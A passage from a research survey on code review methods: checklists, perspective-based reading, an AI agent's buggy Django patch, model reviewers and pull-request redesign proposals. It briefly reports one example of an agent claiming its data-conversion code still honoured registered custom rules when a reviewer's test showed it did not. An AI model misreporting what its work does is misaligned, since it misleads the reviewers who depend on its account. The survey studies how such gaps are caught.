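Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, warn that theories from formal inspections don't transfer seamlessly to modern code review, which has no meeting and much less structure. They asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review a 160-line Java change that let users register for a website. The change had two security flaws. It logged the user's email address and unencrypted password when a database query failed, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm long known to be weak.

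| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The last figure is 28 of 41. The published table gives 61 percent, which looks like a slip.)

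Instructing reviewers to look for security problems raised the share of flaws found from 12 to 54 percent, a factor of about four and a half. Braz and colleagues describe instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. The checklists added no significant improvement.

This experiment partly fills a gap in the work on defect-based reading, where no group was given a narrow job without a procedure. Here a narrow job was enough to produce a large gain, so much of the original scenarios' benefit may have come from telling each reader what to look for. A checklist isn't a step-by-step procedure, though, so a good scenario might still have helped.

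It's less clear that the result applies to omissions, because both flaws were wrong code that a reviewer could see. A reviewer told to think about security can look for passwords and encryption, but missing behaviour has no line to examine. In the costume-shop run in which students weren't told to look for missing content, though, they found very little of it, which suggests that a reminder helps.

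A reminder can't supply knowledge, however, and lack of knowledge was the most common reason participants gave for overlooking MD5. One instructed participant assumed that another part of the software could set the algorithm, an easy mistake to make when reading only a diff.

Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, tested a technique closer to a procedure. They analysed reviews by 67 professional Java developers, most of whom rarely reviewed code. Each developer looked for functional defects in three changes to the text editor jEdit. The changes contained 3, 9 and 10 defects. One group worked without guidance, another had an 18-item checklist, and the third had a guided checklist. In the guided version, software went through the classes and methods one at a time, highlighting the code and showing only the relevant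 questions.

| | No guidance | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 29 | 23 | 15 |
| Small change, 3 defects | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Large change A, 9 defects | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Large change B, 10 defects | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| All three | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Mean total time | 51 minutes | 52 minutes | 82 minutes |

The overall differences in defects found were not significant. In one analysis, the guided checklist had a significant advantage on the small change, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for factors such as stress and review time. A few very slow reviewers probably account for much of the extra half hour, since the medians differ by only about ten minutes.

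This is weak evidence against guidance, because nearly everyone did badly. The median developer found no defects in any one of the changes, and 39 developers had already worked more than eight hours that day. The reviews may have been too hard for them.

The guided checklist was also a poor test of reading for omissions. It led reviewers through the classes and methods in the change, so no step directed them to a method the author should have written but didn't. Neither 2022 experiment tested the alternative of going through the request one requirement at a time.

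An experiment described in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) had some reviewers read the tests before the production code. They found more defects in the tests than the other reviewers did, but the same proportion of defects in the production code. This is the closest experiment to the tester's perspective, but reading the author's tests, which may have the same gaps as the code, is very different from writing one's own.

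Experienced reviewers might not follow a procedure. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed expert reviewers at work and found that they used opportunistic strategies. Some of NASA's developers also went back to their usual technique. A single habit, such as writing down three tests before opening the diff, seems easier to adopt than a full scenario.

### A Django patch that accepts the number 1

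A patch from the study by Guo and colleagues shows which steps might help. In the web framework Django, the `__isnull` lookup finds database records in which a field is empty, if the programmer passes `True`, or filled in, if they pass `False`. The issue asked for the lookup to reject non-boolean values, meaning anything other than `True` or `False`. The agent added a check like this one, along with a test (the second line here is a stand-in):

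```
+ if self.rhs not in (True, False):
+     raise ValueError("Use True or False.")
```

Here `self.rhs` is the value the programmer passed. The check is in the right place and reads like a direct translation of the issue. But Python treats 1 as equal to `True` and 0 as equal to `False`, so the check accepts both numbers, and the official test fails.

Suppose a reviewer takes the tester's perspective and reads only the issue. The obvious tests are `True`, `False` and a piece of text such as `"yes"`, and the patch passes all three. The reviewer then asks whether a programmer could interpret the requirement differently. One programmer might reject values whose *type* isn't boolean, while another might reject values that don't *equal* `True` or `False`. To tell these versions apart, the reviewer needs a value that equals a boolean without being one, which leads to 1 and 0:

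| Value | What the issue requires | What the patch does |
|---|---|---|
| `True`, `False` | Accept | Accepts |
| `"yes"` | Reject | Rejects |
| `None` | Reject | Rejects |
| 2 | Reject | Rejects |
| 1, 0 | Reject | Accepts |

A reviewer who doesn't know Python's rule about equality can still try 1 because programmers often write it for "true", and will then see the test fail. But a reviewer who follows the same instructions and tries only `"yes"`, `None` and 2 will approve the patch.

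The missing-functionality scenario from defect-based reading wouldn't help. These are the relevant steps of both techniques:

| Step | Would it expose the gap? |
|---|---|
| **Tester:** write tests for the requirement | Only if the reader happens to choose 1 or 0 |
| **Tester:** is there enough information to know what counts as a pass? | Probably not, because the required result for each value seems clear |
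| **Tester:** could a programmer interpret the requirement differently? | Yes, if the reader thinks of both type and equality |
| **Tester:** does the requirement fit what the reader knows about such systems? | Possibly, if the reader knows that people pass 1 for `True` |
| **Scenario:** are any limits on precision or response time missing? | No |
| **Scenario:** does any sequence of events have no output, or several? | No |
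| **Scenario:** can the system move into several modes at once? | No, because the lookup has no modes |

For the scenario's second step, the reader would list two events, the lookup receiving a boolean and the lookup receiving anything else. Each has exactly one outcome, so the issue passes. The scenario is designed to find gaps in requirements, but this requirement covers 1 as fully as it covers `"yes"`, and the gap is in the code.

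Writing the tests before opening the diff could plausibly stop a human reviewer from copying the agent's assumptions, but results from models suggest the opposite. Guo and colleagues suspected that a model that had seen a patch would write tests that favoured it. In 32 attempts on Django, they found no test that passed on the agent's patch and failed on the correct one, and tests written without the patch did worse.

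This worked example shows only that a reviewer following the steps could find the problem. Nobody has measured how many would think of trying 1, and a reviewer who knows Python well could also spot the problem from the diff alone. The open sessions in the password example are harder to find, but a reader taking the user's perspective might notice them. Someone writing a help page would have to explain when to reset a password, and "someone else has got into my account" is an obvious reason.

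### Benefits and costs

The argument for using these techniques on agent-written changes is that they make the reviewer start from the requirement. This is convincing for coding omissions, but it is based on how the techniques work rather than on measurements of people reading diffs.

Even if the benefits carried over completely, they would be modest. PBR helped the Brazilian students find more omissions, but they still missed most of them. Reviewers also have little time. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites a GitHub report that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. It also cites data from the analytics vendor Faros AI comparing each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. In the high-use periods, the median time in review was 441.5 percent longer, and 31.3 percent more pull requests were merged without any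 review. A full set of perspectives would not be worth the reviewers' time for most of these changes, but it makes more sense for features where an omission could do serious harm, such as payments or account access.

Vague requests are a more basic problem. If the request is "Fix the password reset", the reviewer has nothing to write tests from and will probably work out the requirements from the code, which defeats the purpose of checking the code against them. The tester's first question, whether there is enough information to know what to test, would at least expose the vagueness. But asking it before the agent starts work would save rework, because the answer could still change what the agent builds.

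### Giving the perspectives to model reviewers

The effort of reading matters less if language models do it. *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025) defines 11 perspectives for such reviews, drawn up with experienced project managers. They are items to check, so they resemble the defect classes of defect-based reading more than the roles of PBR.

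*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers. A person reads a diff, while an agent can consider the full file, tests, history and documentation together. This helps when the missing rule is written down somewhere in the project, but not when nobody recorded it.

The tests so far give little support for dividing a review among roles. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) studied Hydra-Reviewer, in which 18 agents each comment on one aspect of code quality and a model combines their comments. A single agent given all 18 sets of instructions did about as well or better, at lower cost. However, both systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and model judges scored the comments for qualities such as clarity, relevance and accuracy, which don't show how many defects a review missed.

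*The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) measured omissions directly, though in design documents instead of diffs. The study tested a Google plugin that reviews a design in five stages, using agents with different personas. Farrag had a model plant nine defects in each of 47 public documents. Three of the nine were decisions that appeared in a scripted conversation between the developer and the drafting agent but not in the document. In one design that required event logging, the missing decision was to disable disk writes during tests.

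| Reviewer | Omitted decisions found | Defects found that were visible in the document |
|---|---|---|
| Single reviewer with the conversation | 94.8% | 87.5% |
| Single reviewer, document only | 62.4% | 88.4% |
| The same, without a list of defect types to look for | 62.9% | 84.4% |
| Five-stage review, document only | 53.9% | 79.4% |

The five-stage review took about nine minutes, five times as long as a single review, and found fewer defects. Three single reviews together found 31 omitted decisions that the five-stage review missed, and missed only 9 that it found. This is evidence against elaborate role-playing, but it doesn't test PBR, because the personas were not PBR's user, designer and tester. The plugin also ran without the project's code or a person to answer its questions.

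Telling the model what kinds of defect to look for made no difference to how well it found omissions, whereas a one-line instruction had a large effect on the people in the security experiment. The two sets of model runs were a week apart and used different software versions, but an effect that large should still have been visible. Perhaps a model asked to review a document already looks for every kind of defect it can detect.

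Information helped much more than roles did. Of the 141 omitted decisions, the single reviewer with only the document missed 43 in all three of its runs. With the conversation, the same model found those decisions in 110 of 129 attempts. This is partly unsurprising, because the conversation contained the answers. Each decision was also clear in the conversation, which is often not the case in real ones, and reviewers can't use a conversation to find a requirement that nobody discussed.

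For code, the benefit of such records seems to be smaller. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) had model reviewers examine 339 agent-written changes with 882 known problems, which a model had identified by comparing the changes with reference solutions. Reviewers with the diff and the repository found 23.0 percent of the problems. Adding the full record of the agent's work raised this to 25.9 percent, while adding a shorter version containing the agent's messages raised it to 29.0 percent. The problems were not all omissions, so the gain for missing behaviour alone could be larger or smaller.

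In one of their examples, an agent added a new way to convert data and wrote that it would still follow any custom rules developers had registered. The reviewer tested this claim by registering a rule that always returned 999, but the new code returned 1. This applies the tester's perspective to the agent's own account, and it works well for omissions that contradict something the agent has claimed.

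### Proposals to redesign the pull request

If the request and conversation behind a change are so useful, reviewers should probably see them. Treude and Baltes examined 50 documents, mostly from companies and open-source maintainers, about how pull requests should change now that agents write so much code. Several of the documents propose attaching a record of the agent's session to the change. One company, Zed, has built a tool in which developers review changes inside the conversation with the agent instead of opening a pull request.

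Six of the documents propose reviewing the instructions given to the agent. Two suggest doing this before reviewing the code, which would bring back a form of requirements inspection, where researchers have tested the reading techniques most. The other four suggest reviewing the instructions instead of the code. That would be risky because the code can have an omission even when the instructions are fine, as happened with the Django patch.

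The review-tool vendor Propel proposes a less drastic change, which is to keep the diff and add a structured statement of the agent's goal, scope and constraints, and of the evidence to expect. This would give a tester something to work from if the statement comes from the person who wanted the change. If the agent writes it afterwards, it may omit the same things as the code. Reviewers seem to want this kind of information. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 119 respondents (59.5 percent) described conditions for reviewing AI-written work, such as a human explanation of the change, an accurate description and a clear owner.

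In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) propose, but haven't tested, a longer process in which specialised agents prepare the pull request, add context, suggest reviewers and help with the review, while people make the main decisions. They also cite a finding that reviewers with AI assistance reported more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones, which should worry anyone building such a system.

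None of the 50 documents measured whether a redesign improves review. Treude and Baltes plan an experiment in which four groups of developers review agent-written changes, using either the diff alone or the diff plus the prompt, a short rationale or the full session record. The experiment should show whether people find more defects when they can see the request, but not whether a reading technique helps them use it, because no group will receive one.
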